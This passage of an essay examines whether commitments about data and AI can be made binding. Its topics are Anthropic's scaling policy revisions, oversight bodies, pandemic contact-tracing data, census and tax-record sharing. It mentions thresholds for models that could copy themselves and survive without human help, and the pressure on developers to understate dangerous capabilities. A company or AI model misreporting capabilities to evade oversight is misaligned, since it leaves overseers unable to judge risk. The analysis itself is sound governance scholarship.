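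Even at full strength, the trust can protect a particular promise only indirectly. The trustees elect directors but do not vote on what customers may do with Claude, or on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which the company has revised several times. Under the July 2026 version of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its reports on the risks of its models. The policy also suggests that the best arrangement for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but Anthropic has not given its own reviewers that power.

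### Data trusts and public inspectors

A data trust gives the decision to trustees whose only job is to look after the data. They hold rights over a dataset and owe a legal duty to the people it describes, so a company that wants to use the data must ask them. There are more reports about data trusts than there are working trusts. The best-known proposal, for a "smart" district in Toronto planned by Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, ended when Sidewalk abandoned the project in 2020.

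UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data from half a million volunteers, does much the same job as a data trust, though it isn't one in the strict sense. It decides which researchers may use the data and for what. Its history suggests that an independent steward can reinterpret a promise too. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that the charity had given insurance-sector companies access for research, although it had promised in the early 2000s that insurers would get none. The charity replied that the data did not identify anyone, that the projects were proper health research, and that volunteers had received updated information when they joined.

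Public inspectors get their powers from statute. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers the large sets of personal data that intelligence agencies keep, which are mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. Before an agency can keep and search such a dataset, a minister must sign a warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. The commissioners are current or former senior judges. The prime minister appoints them for three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges and the Lord Chancellor, and can generally remove them early only if both houses of Parliament agree. The commissioners' office can inspect the agencies, and agency staff must give it the information it needs.

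Parliament can still change the rule. In 2024 it created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner approves a category of data, the agency can add datasets to it without a separate warrant for each. The agencies wanted this change, but they had to argue for it publicly before Parliament.

### Advice and legal power compared

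| Outsiders | Who appoints them | What they can see | Can they block a change? | Who can remove them or change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel | DeepMind | Everything at DeepMind Health except patients' records | No | DeepMind |
| Axon's board | Axon at first, later with the board | Product plans, in confidence | No | Axon |
| Fitbit trustee | Google, with the Commission's approval | Google's records, staff and systems | No, but the Commission can | The Commission |
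| OpenAI's safety committee | The OpenAI Foundation | Safety information and, through its chair, board meetings | Yes, on safety and security | The foundation, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, after Anthropic's first choices | Notice of major corporate changes | Only by choosing directors | Stockholders with a large majority, under the 2023 terms |
| Judicial commissioners | The prime minister, on others' recommendation | The agencies' records and systems | Yes | Parliament |

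Both advisory bodies improved their companies' conduct on many smaller matters but failed when management wanted something badly enough. DeepMind's panel disappeared in the reorganisation it had warned about. A company can drop an advisory body when its advice becomes too hard to follow, which is when the people relying on a promise most need the company to keep it.

All but one of the bodies with legal power oversee a company or agency that needed something only a public authority could grant. Google wanted to buy Fitbit, OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the intelligence agencies wanted warrants. A regulator can demand outside control at such a moment, but a company that needs no permission can decline. Anthropic's trust is the exception, since its founders set it up voluntarily, before they had public shareholders to persuade.

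These cases are too few, and differ too much in ways unrelated to oversight, to show that legal power works better overall. The failures at DeepMind and Axon show that a company can override its advisers, but the lack of a known breach at Fitbit proves little because the trustee's reports are secret. DeepMind and Axon also invited scrutiny that many of their competitors avoided, so their failures are unusually well documented.

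### Expertise, accountability and empty vetoes

Critics of outside control doubt that outsiders understand what they are supervising. In 2017 Quartz observed that DeepMind's reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data. A budget helps, since the reviewers could hire lawyers and security engineers to answer questions they could not. It helps less with a frontier AI model, because many of the people who understand these models best work for the company or its competitors.

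Outsiders may also be accountable to nobody. Huppert himself asked why the public should have trusted nine people DeepMind had chosen. Around 40 civil rights groups told Axon's board at the outset that it would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Most of the campaigners Axon invited declined to join. An elected council can claim a mandate that a panel of experts lacks, but it may not examine what it approves closely. San Diego's councillors barely discussed the streetlights they approved.

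The most serious difficulty is that outsiders can't veto a change they don't know about. Companies will often share plans only in confidence, which limited both advisory bodies. DeepMind's reviewers were free to speak publicly, but for that reason could not learn about some plans at Alphabet, where the decision that ended their work was made. Members of Axon's advisory body signed limited confidentiality agreements and saw products early, but could not warn the public about products still in development.

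Even judges with a statutory veto can approve things they would have refused had they known the facts. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the commissioners' office that one of its computer systems lacked proper controls on copying and deleting data. People inside MI5 had known of the problems for years, while commissioners had been approving warrants based on MI5's assurances that it handled the data lawfully. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully. The inspectors had always had the right to look at the system, but they did not know where to look until MI5 told them.

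## The view that commitments should stay open to revision

People who favour open revision doubt that it is always an improvement to make promises harder to change, as law, technical limits and outside control all aim to do. People who make promises about a new technology still have most of their learning ahead of them, and what they learn may make a promise pointless or even harmful. Rigid rules also tempt people to misjudge the facts that would trigger them. On this view, function creep is wrong because nobody admits to the change, so the remedy is to make changes openly and explain why.

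### Useful data that nobody planned to use

Health research provides some of the best examples. In 1998 a paper in the *Lancet* suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), and many parents began refusing the vaccine. Researchers in Denmark could check for a link because family doctors reported each MMR vaccination to the state in order to be paid, and a separate register held psychiatric diagnoses. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues linked these records for all 537,303 children born in Denmark from 1991 to 1998. After adjustment for age, family background and other differences, vaccinated children had an 8% lower risk of autism than unvaccinated children, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

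Doctors had filed most of these vaccination records before anyone raised the question. A promise to use them only for payment would have ruled out the study. Asking half a million families for consent would have taken years, and those who agreed might have differed from those who refused.

The study broke no promise, because Danish law already allowed research on such registers. It therefore shows the drawback of promising too narrowly, but does not show that breaking promises is beneficial. Denmark's DAMD database, however, collapsed after its uses multiplied, so the value of one reuse does not justify another.

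### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frontier safety frameworks are the fullest test of this view in AI. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on the safeguards its most capable models need before it trains them further or releases them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

In that first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on American rules for handling dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required certain protections against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build more advanced models before it could protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment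 of new models".

Anthropic expected to update the policy and left the higher levels undefined. But it stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company described the pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in the post *RSPs are pauses done right*.

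*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the policy's escape clause through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, required much less. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

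Anthropic also changed smaller promises. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. According to the policy's changelog, it dropped this general commitment in March 2025 as unnecessarily complex. In May 2025 it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that this hardly affected the risk. It first put level 3 protections into use that month. Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

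### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its level 3 protections as its own commitment. The previous version had required security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model once the highest thresholds were reached. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the industry.

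In return, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

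An appendix lists the cases in which Anthropic would still delay its work. The table shows how the promise developed.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | A competitor at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
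| 3.0 (February 2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors had strong safety measures that it did not match | Only for highly capable models, and only with clear or strong evidence about competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, and possibly in other cases | No duty to pause in the other cases |

Anthropic wrote the four later versions partly in response to problems of definition. It rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice and acknowledged that the threshold was hard to put into practice. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200.

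### Pressure on the people who measure

The main defence of version 3.0 comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it. He helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to secure the model against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

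A simple calculation shows how the pressure works. Let q be the chance, on the available evidence, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let D be what the company loses by declaring this, and H what it loses if it says nothing and the model turns out to be dangerous. A company that weighs only these losses makes the declaration when

qH > D, or q > D/H.

Suppose that H is 50. If declaring means a long pause that costs 40, the company will wait until it is more than 80% sure. If declaring means only a frank report that costs 5, it will declare once it is more than 10% sure. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a harsher rule can produce less honest measurements.

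The conduct of another company, Elon Musk's xAI, suggests that the problem is real. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%.

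Version 3.0 makes it easier for Anthropic to be candid, because a Risk Report can describe the danger as high without triggering a pause. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Candour is still not guaranteed, and Williams and Freund point out that the new documents still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

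The calculation also supports another remedy, which is to have an independent assessor do the measuring. Such an assessor does not bear D and so has no reason to wait for 80% certainty. The pressure Karnofsky describes is therefore as much a reason to use one as to drop the pause. He replies that suitable assessors are scarce. Government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company, and many nonprofits with the right expertise have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. This scarcity explains a delay in handing over the job, but it is not an argument against handing it over.

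### The collective-action argument

Even with perfect measurements, Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to commit to pausing alone. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its place at the frontier and its ability to do useful safety research. This is a collective-action problem, in which nobody can achieve a good result alone and anyone who tries may end up worse off.

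Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the American political climate had turned against regulation. The evidence was also less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing in this "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and encourage its competitors.

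Some critics compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone hold back but gains by racing no matter what the others do. In that case, a promise to hold back if others do the same can help. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he believes that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so no promise by Anthropic would slow them down.

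He may be right about those companies, but every developer can make the same argument about every other, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a cautious company stops being cautious if it keeps up with a reckless one by behaving the same way. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but think it obliges Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation than the company has. Companies have some influence over the political climate that they cite as a constraint.

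### What readers had relied on

Many critics objected more to Anthropic breaking its old policy than to the new policy itself. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change a broken promise and said people had based career decisions on that promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and had never said that it could not change.

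This defence is literally correct, but it leaves little of the promise. If a company can lift a restriction whenever the restriction starts to matter, outsiders can rely only on its current intentions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 but accepted part of the criticism. Thomas said that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were, and he agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who were worried about safety.

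Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Habryka both considered the old policy unworkable and preferred that Anthropic change it openly rather than break it silently. They still thought Anthropic should lose some trust for the change. These views are consistent, because if people could break promises for good reasons without losing trust, everyone would soon find reasons to break theirs.

Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in an interview with *TIME*, which Mowshowitz quotes. Painter liked the new emphasis on public risk reports, but feared that without fixed thresholds there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. This is function creep applied to risk, since each report might describe a level only slightly worse than the last. A fixed threshold may be slightly misplaced, but it requires someone to make a decision.

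The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, expects voluntary promises to fail regardless of their terms. Writing for the group, Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing firms that pay for frontier models will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Gallagher also criticises a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53, which a later section examines. But she agrees with Anthropic that the old policy failed because it bound only one company. She wants an independent body to write the standards for all AI companies, much as American companies follow accounting rules that they did not write.

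### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other safeguards. They preferred the third option because they thought a company should be honest about a commitment it would not follow.

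They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, and noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress, and could have made more firm commitments without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

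Their conclusion depends heavily on their belief that Anthropic was never likely to pause. If they are right, version 3.0 gave up little protection and replaced a misleading statement with a more accurate one. It gave up more protection if the old promise had even a modest chance of holding.

Anthropic can pause without having promised to. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its formal commitments do not cover. Mowshowitz, who doubted in April that Anthropic would pause, promised to admit he was wrong if it ever did so for an extended period at an important cost. A voluntary pause would show what the managers at the time were willing to do, but little about what less willing managers would do without a promise binding them.

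### Changing a promise or making a conditional one

Uncertainty about the future is a good reason to promise less or to attach conditions. It is a weaker reason to make a firm promise and change the terms later, because other people act on the promise in the meantime. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules is compatible with rules that state in advance what will happen in different circumstances, and people can plan around such rules.

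Competition between AI developers was foreseeable. METR's first post on such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, proposed an escape clause for it. Anthropic could have written in the main text in 2023 that it would pause only if its main competitors did. That would have impressed fewer people. Changing the commitment afterwards is a problem because the company gained trust and recruits from the firmer wording, then dropped it when it became burdensome.

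The ambiguity of the tests was harder to foresee, but the old policy already covered it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic took this precaution in May 2025, when it applied its level 3 protections. The tests did not, however, provide evidence strong enough to persuade governments. That is a good reason to expect the policy to have less political effect, and perhaps to redesign the tests, but it is not in itself a reason to drop the pause.

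Conditional promises also have problems, because someone has to judge whether the condition holds. Version 3.0 requires strong evidence about competitors' safety measures, which Karnofsky admits are very hard to observe. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it might relax if others were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither of the new conditions for a delay is met.

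Some circumstances are also too complicated to capture in a rule. Karnofsky believes that pausing unilaterally could sometimes be right and has a private document describing when, but he doubts that he could turn it into a reliable rule. Others cannot rely on a private document, but publishing it as guidance, with a warning that it might be wrong, would at least let outsiders ask why Anthropic had not followed it.

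The case for open revision therefore mostly supports making promises conditional from the start. Revision is still necessary when something happens that nobody foresaw, or when an existing promise was badly designed.

### Rules for changing a promise openly

Six rules would let a promise change without deceiving the people who rely on it. The table applies them to version 3.0.

| Rule | Did the February 2026 revision meet it? |
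|---|---|
| Announce the change before it takes effect | No. Anthropic published it on the day it took effect |
| Give the real reasons | Yes, in detail, including what had gone wrong |
| Wait long enough for people to object or leave | No |
| Do not apply new terms to data people gave under old ones | Not directly relevant, though Anthropic kept its existing protections |
| Let outsiders review the change first | Partly. Karnofsky received private comments on drafts, but no outside body could refuse the change |
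| Write the conditions for change in at the start | Partly. The escape clause covered careless competitors, but Anthropic replaced the policy instead of using the clause |

Anthropic did best at giving reasons. It also acted before it had a model that required the decision, which is better than abandoning a safeguard just before a release. But its rule for future changes is weak. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on" the date it takes effect, which allows it to give no advance notice.

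The rule about old data matters most for ordinary records. The Federal Trade Commission applied this principle to Gateway Learning, and it lets people refuse new terms without losing the protection they were promised. Medical research is harder, because asking everyone for permission again could have made a study like the Danish one impossible. The original promise could allow approved research and name who approves it.

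Capability promises have no old data to set aside, so they must rely more on notice and waiting periods. A waiting period should apply only to changes that weaken a promise, since nobody benefits from delaying a new safeguard. Companies and their critics may disagree about which changes weaken a promise. Anthropic's decision to show its unredacted reports to fewer employees reduced the risk of leaks, but it also reduced the number of people who could notice a misleading report. An outside reviewer could settle such disputes before a change took effect.

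Karnofsky considered version 3.0 urgent because the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day. But he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and according to Thomas, many employees had been able to read a near-final draft for at least three months. Anthropic could have published that draft when it showed it to staff, giving everyone else three months' notice without delaying the change.

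## Can a government bind itself? Pandemic, census and tax data

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because it had written the rule itself. A government that puts a promise into a statute may be able to do much the same. People who trust binding law reply that ministers and police chiefs cannot change a statute on their own, and that courts will enforce it against them. Sceptics answer that a government can interpret its statutes broadly in its own favour and, if that fails, can usually get the legislature to amend them.

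The Covid pandemic provided a rough natural experiment on this question. Governments collected similar data for the same stated purpose at about the same time, but under different laws.

### Four contact-tracing systems

Singapore's TraceTogether used Bluetooth signals from phones and small tokens to record which users had been near one another. The records stayed encrypted on the device and expired after 25 days unless an infected user uploaded them. On 8 June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data were "purely for contact tracing, period", as Tham (2021) recounts in *TraceTogether data will be used with utmost restraint*.

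This was wrong from the start, because the Criminal Procedure Code let the police demand any data they needed for an investigation. Balakrishnan later told parliament that neither he nor his engineers had thought of the code. According to the news site Mothership (2021), he learned of the problem in late October, after a member of the public asked whether he was certain the police would not use the data in murder cases. By then the police had already requested data once. Ministers discussed what to do for about two months. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when a junior minister answered an MP's question (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*).

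Ministers considered exempting the data from the code, which would have restored the promise, but decided instead to limit police access to serious crimes. Parliament passed a law to that effect in February. MDDI, the digital ministry, lists seven categories of serious crime in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. The limits apply regardless of any other law, and an official who breaks them faces up to two years in prison.

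The law narrowed police powers but still left them broader than the public had been told. Parliament passed it under an urgent procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. The governing party held 83 of the 93 elected seats, so it could have loosened the law just as quickly.

In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while 390,000 joined the programme. Those figures are weak evidence about trust, because the government had already announced that people would need the app or a token to enter many public places.

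The police had requested data once, for a murder in May 2020, but got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app (Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*). In February 2024 the government announced that it had deleted all the personal data except the data relating to that murder. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) explains that the police will keep these data indefinitely in case somebody challenges the conviction or sentence. That is a fair reason, but in 2021 Balakrishnan had said that such data would be deleted once court proceedings ended.

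In Western Australia, people had to register when they entered shops, restaurants and other venues, and many did so with the state's SafeWA app. The state assured them that it would use the data only for contact tracing, according to *When Trust Fails Purpose*, a legal study of the case. Police then obtained check-in data during investigations into serious crimes, and refused when the government asked them to stop. The police commissioner reasoned that officers may access any information unless a law expressly forbids it, according to iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

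The state's premier therefore needed parliament's help to keep his government's promise. In June 2021 the government introduced a law restricting the data to contact tracing. The government had counted two occasions on which police obtained data, but the state's auditor general found three, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*.

Germany's Luca app held similar information about visits to bars and restaurants, including names, addresses and phone numbers, but federal law allowed only health authorities to use it. In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, and investigators looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the app's data. The office obtained details of 21 people and passed them to the police, who contacted them. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (The National, 2022)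 reports that prosecutors later admitted there had been "no legal basis" for this and promised to stop using the data. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings. He expressed concern in the announcement, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca App*, about how both the prosecutors and the health office had handled a rule that was no longer new.

Australia's federal government launched a Bluetooth app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020, and parliament passed a law specifically for it less than three weeks later. Using the data for anything but contact tracing became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if another law would have allowed it. The government had to delete the central data when it no longer needed the app. Users had to consent before uploading information about their contacts, and the data had to stay in Australia, according to the *COVIDSafe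 report November 2020–May 2021* from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator.

The statute also led to regular reports. The inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies found that they had collected some COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully gathering other data, as the law permitted. For example, an agency that copied a suspect's whole phone under a warrant would also copy the app's encrypted records. The inspector-general found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted, decrypted or used the data. OAIC's *COVIDSafe report November 2021–May 2022* repeated this finding. The government shut the app down in August 2022.

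| System | Promise | Legal form at the time | Breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | A minister's statement, which the criminal code overrode | Police requested data once, lawfully | A law allowing police use for seven kinds of serious crime |
| SafeWA | Contact tracing only | A government assurance, with no ban on police use | Police obtained data three times, lawfully | A law restricting the data to contact tracing |
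| Luca | Health authorities only | A federal ban on other uses | Police obtained 21 people's details, unlawfully | An apology and regulatory proceedings |
| COVIDSafe | Contact tracing only | A dedicated statute with criminal penalties | None found, apart from permitted incidental collection | Not needed |

COVIDSafe had the strongest law and the cleanest record, but the police might have ignored it even without the law, because it held little that they would have wanted. Information Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases* shows how rarely health officials could use it. SafeWA, by contrast, had recorded more than 245 million check-ins by June 2021, according to InnovationAus' *WA Police accessed COVID check-in app data*. Each check-in gave a place and a time, which detectives need when they are looking for witnesses.

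SafeWA and Luca make a better comparison because both held records of who had been where. In both places the police asked for the data and got them, despite the German ban. But the ban left the Mainz prosecutors with no legal argument for continuing, whereas the police in Western Australia could refuse to stop until the law changed.

### The census in wartime

Governments faced fairly mild pressure to break their promises about pandemic apps, since a few detectives wanted a few records. The pressure on the US census in the Second World War was much greater. The law required the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential, and President Roosevelt told people in his proclamation for the 1940 census that they need not fear any disclosure about themselves. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the Second War Powers Act became law on 27 March 1942. One of its sections let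 the bureau give other agencies information about individuals for use in the war.

In 2000, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer used archival records to show that the Census Bureau had supplied counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, some no bigger than a city block. The army used such figures to plan the removal of more than 100,000 people from the West Coast. Because the counts contained no names, the bureau could produce them without breaching its confidentiality rule, which protected each person's answers but not the group.

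In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer published evidence that the bureau had also disclosed names. In August 1943 the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, DC, area. The bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people within about a week. Congress let the wartime exception lapse in 1947, but the public did not learn about the list until 2007.

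This is the sceptics' best case. Congress could suspend the confidentiality rule instead of breaking it, and did so just when some of the people in the records most needed protection. Supporters of binding law can reply that the bureau at least needed an act of Congress before it could lawfully hand over names. But Anderson and Seltzer found that in January 1942 the bureau's director had told advisers he would help the military check on individuals if necessary. The delay may have been due more to the military not asking than to the law.

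A constitution can bind the legislature too. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court halted a national census because the census law would have let officials use people's answers to correct local population registers and pass some of the data to other authorities. Parliament had to rewrite the law, and the census did not take place until 1987. But a constitutional right protects people only if officials follow the rules made under it, and officials in Mainz did not follow them.

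### Tax records and deportation

Congress restricted the sharing of US tax records in 1976, after the Watergate scandal revealed how President Nixon's administration had used them against its enemies. Section 6103 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 6103) makes tax information confidential and lists the exceptions. One exception, paragraph (i)(2), lets another agency obtain a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The agency must request it in writing and give the person's name and address. Only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation.

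Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns. Plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits described below say the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had consistently assured taxpayers that it would not let their information be used for immigration enforcement (*Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent Jan. 30 2026 Filing*). In April 2025 the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement allowing ICE to check names and addresses against tax records. The acting head of the IRS resigned in protest (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

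That summer ICE asked for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. Congress had required an agency making such a request to provide an address for each person, so that the agency could look up only people it had already identified. But the IRS's automated procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, as if it were a postcode. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the IRS matched 42,695 of the people by name and tax number without checking the address ICE had given. Some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the 47,289 had incomplete or insufficient addresses.

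ICE also listed the same employee as the contact for all 1.28 million requests, according to *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026) by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, a group of legislators who supported the challenge. One person could hardly have been personally engaged in that many investigations.

Several groups sued, and the courts treated the agreement differently from the way the IRS had carried it out:

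| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Federal district court, Washington, DC | Suspended the procedure and barred further sharing except in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| 5 February 2026 | Federal district court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and Homeland Security from using the addresses they had received |
| 24 February 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, DC | Refused to block the agreement itself, because the law allows ICE to obtain addresses through valid requests |
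| 8 September 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, DC | Upheld the November 2025 order |

The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At the last reported step, a hearing on 7 October 2026, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The September ruling went clearly against the administration. Judge Cornelia Pillard responded to the complaint that the order hindered law enforcement by saying "that's a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

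The February ruling shows that the statute was much narrower than the assurance immigrants had relied on. They had been promised that their tax data would not be used for immigration enforcement, but the statute only set conditions for sharing it. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had never meant the exception to be used on a mass scale just to find addresses, but the court found no such limit in the text. It also gave little weight to the IRS's earlier, more protective interpretation. ICE could probably obtain many taxpayers' latest addresses lawfully if it submitted real addresses and the right investigators made the requests.

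### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, allows a more direct comparison, because the same administration wanted its records for the same purpose in the same year, but a weaker law protected them. In 2013 ICE published a policy against using information from health coverage applications in civil immigration enforcement. In June 2025 the federal health department gave Homeland Security data on Medicaid enrollees from several states, and in July it agreed to let ICE search the records of about 79 million people.

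A group of states sued. In August a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, temporarily blocked the use of the states' data for immigration enforcement, mainly because the departments had reversed a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. The departments then published their reasons. In December 2025 Chhabria ruled that from January they could share basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, because the law clearly allowed it. He kept blocking the sharing of medical information and of data on citizens and permanent residents.

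The difference lies mostly in the statutes. Federal immigration law requires government agencies to provide information about where noncitizens live. That general duty does not override Section 6103, which keeps tax information confidential unless the tax code itself makes an exception. The government had to explain its change of policy on Medicaid data, which took less than five months, but for tax records it has to meet specific conditions or persuade Congress to change them.

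### What the statutes achieved

Prevention is the hardest effect to demonstrate. COVIDSafe is the only one of the pandemic systems with both a strong statute and no known misuse, but few investigators would have wanted its data, so the statute may not be the reason. Section 6103 did not stop the IRS from sending ICE more than 47,000 addresses. It has probably prevented further disclosures since, because without the November 2025 order the IRS could have kept running ICE's lists through the same procedure.

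The statutes were better at exposing breaches. The tax lawsuits forced the IRS to explain its procedure under oath, which revealed the missing addresses. The inspector-general had to report on COVIDSafe even when there was little to report. By contrast, nobody had to tell the public about the Census Bureau's list of 79 people, or about the first police request for TraceTogether data.

Court orders can also limit the damage after a breach, but the Massachusetts order came about six months after ICE received the addresses, too late to help anyone ICE had already found and deported. No court could have issued a similar order against the police in Western Australia, because they had broken no law.

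Under the tax law, an official who wilfully discloses tax information can also face up to five years in prison, and people can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure without proving financial loss. At that minimum, 42,695 disclosures would come to about $42.7 million, which taxpayers would pay. The government is not liable if it misread the law in good faith, but that defence is much weaker now because Pillard warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over". As with the Privacy Act, criminal charges are unlikely while the same administration would have to bring them.

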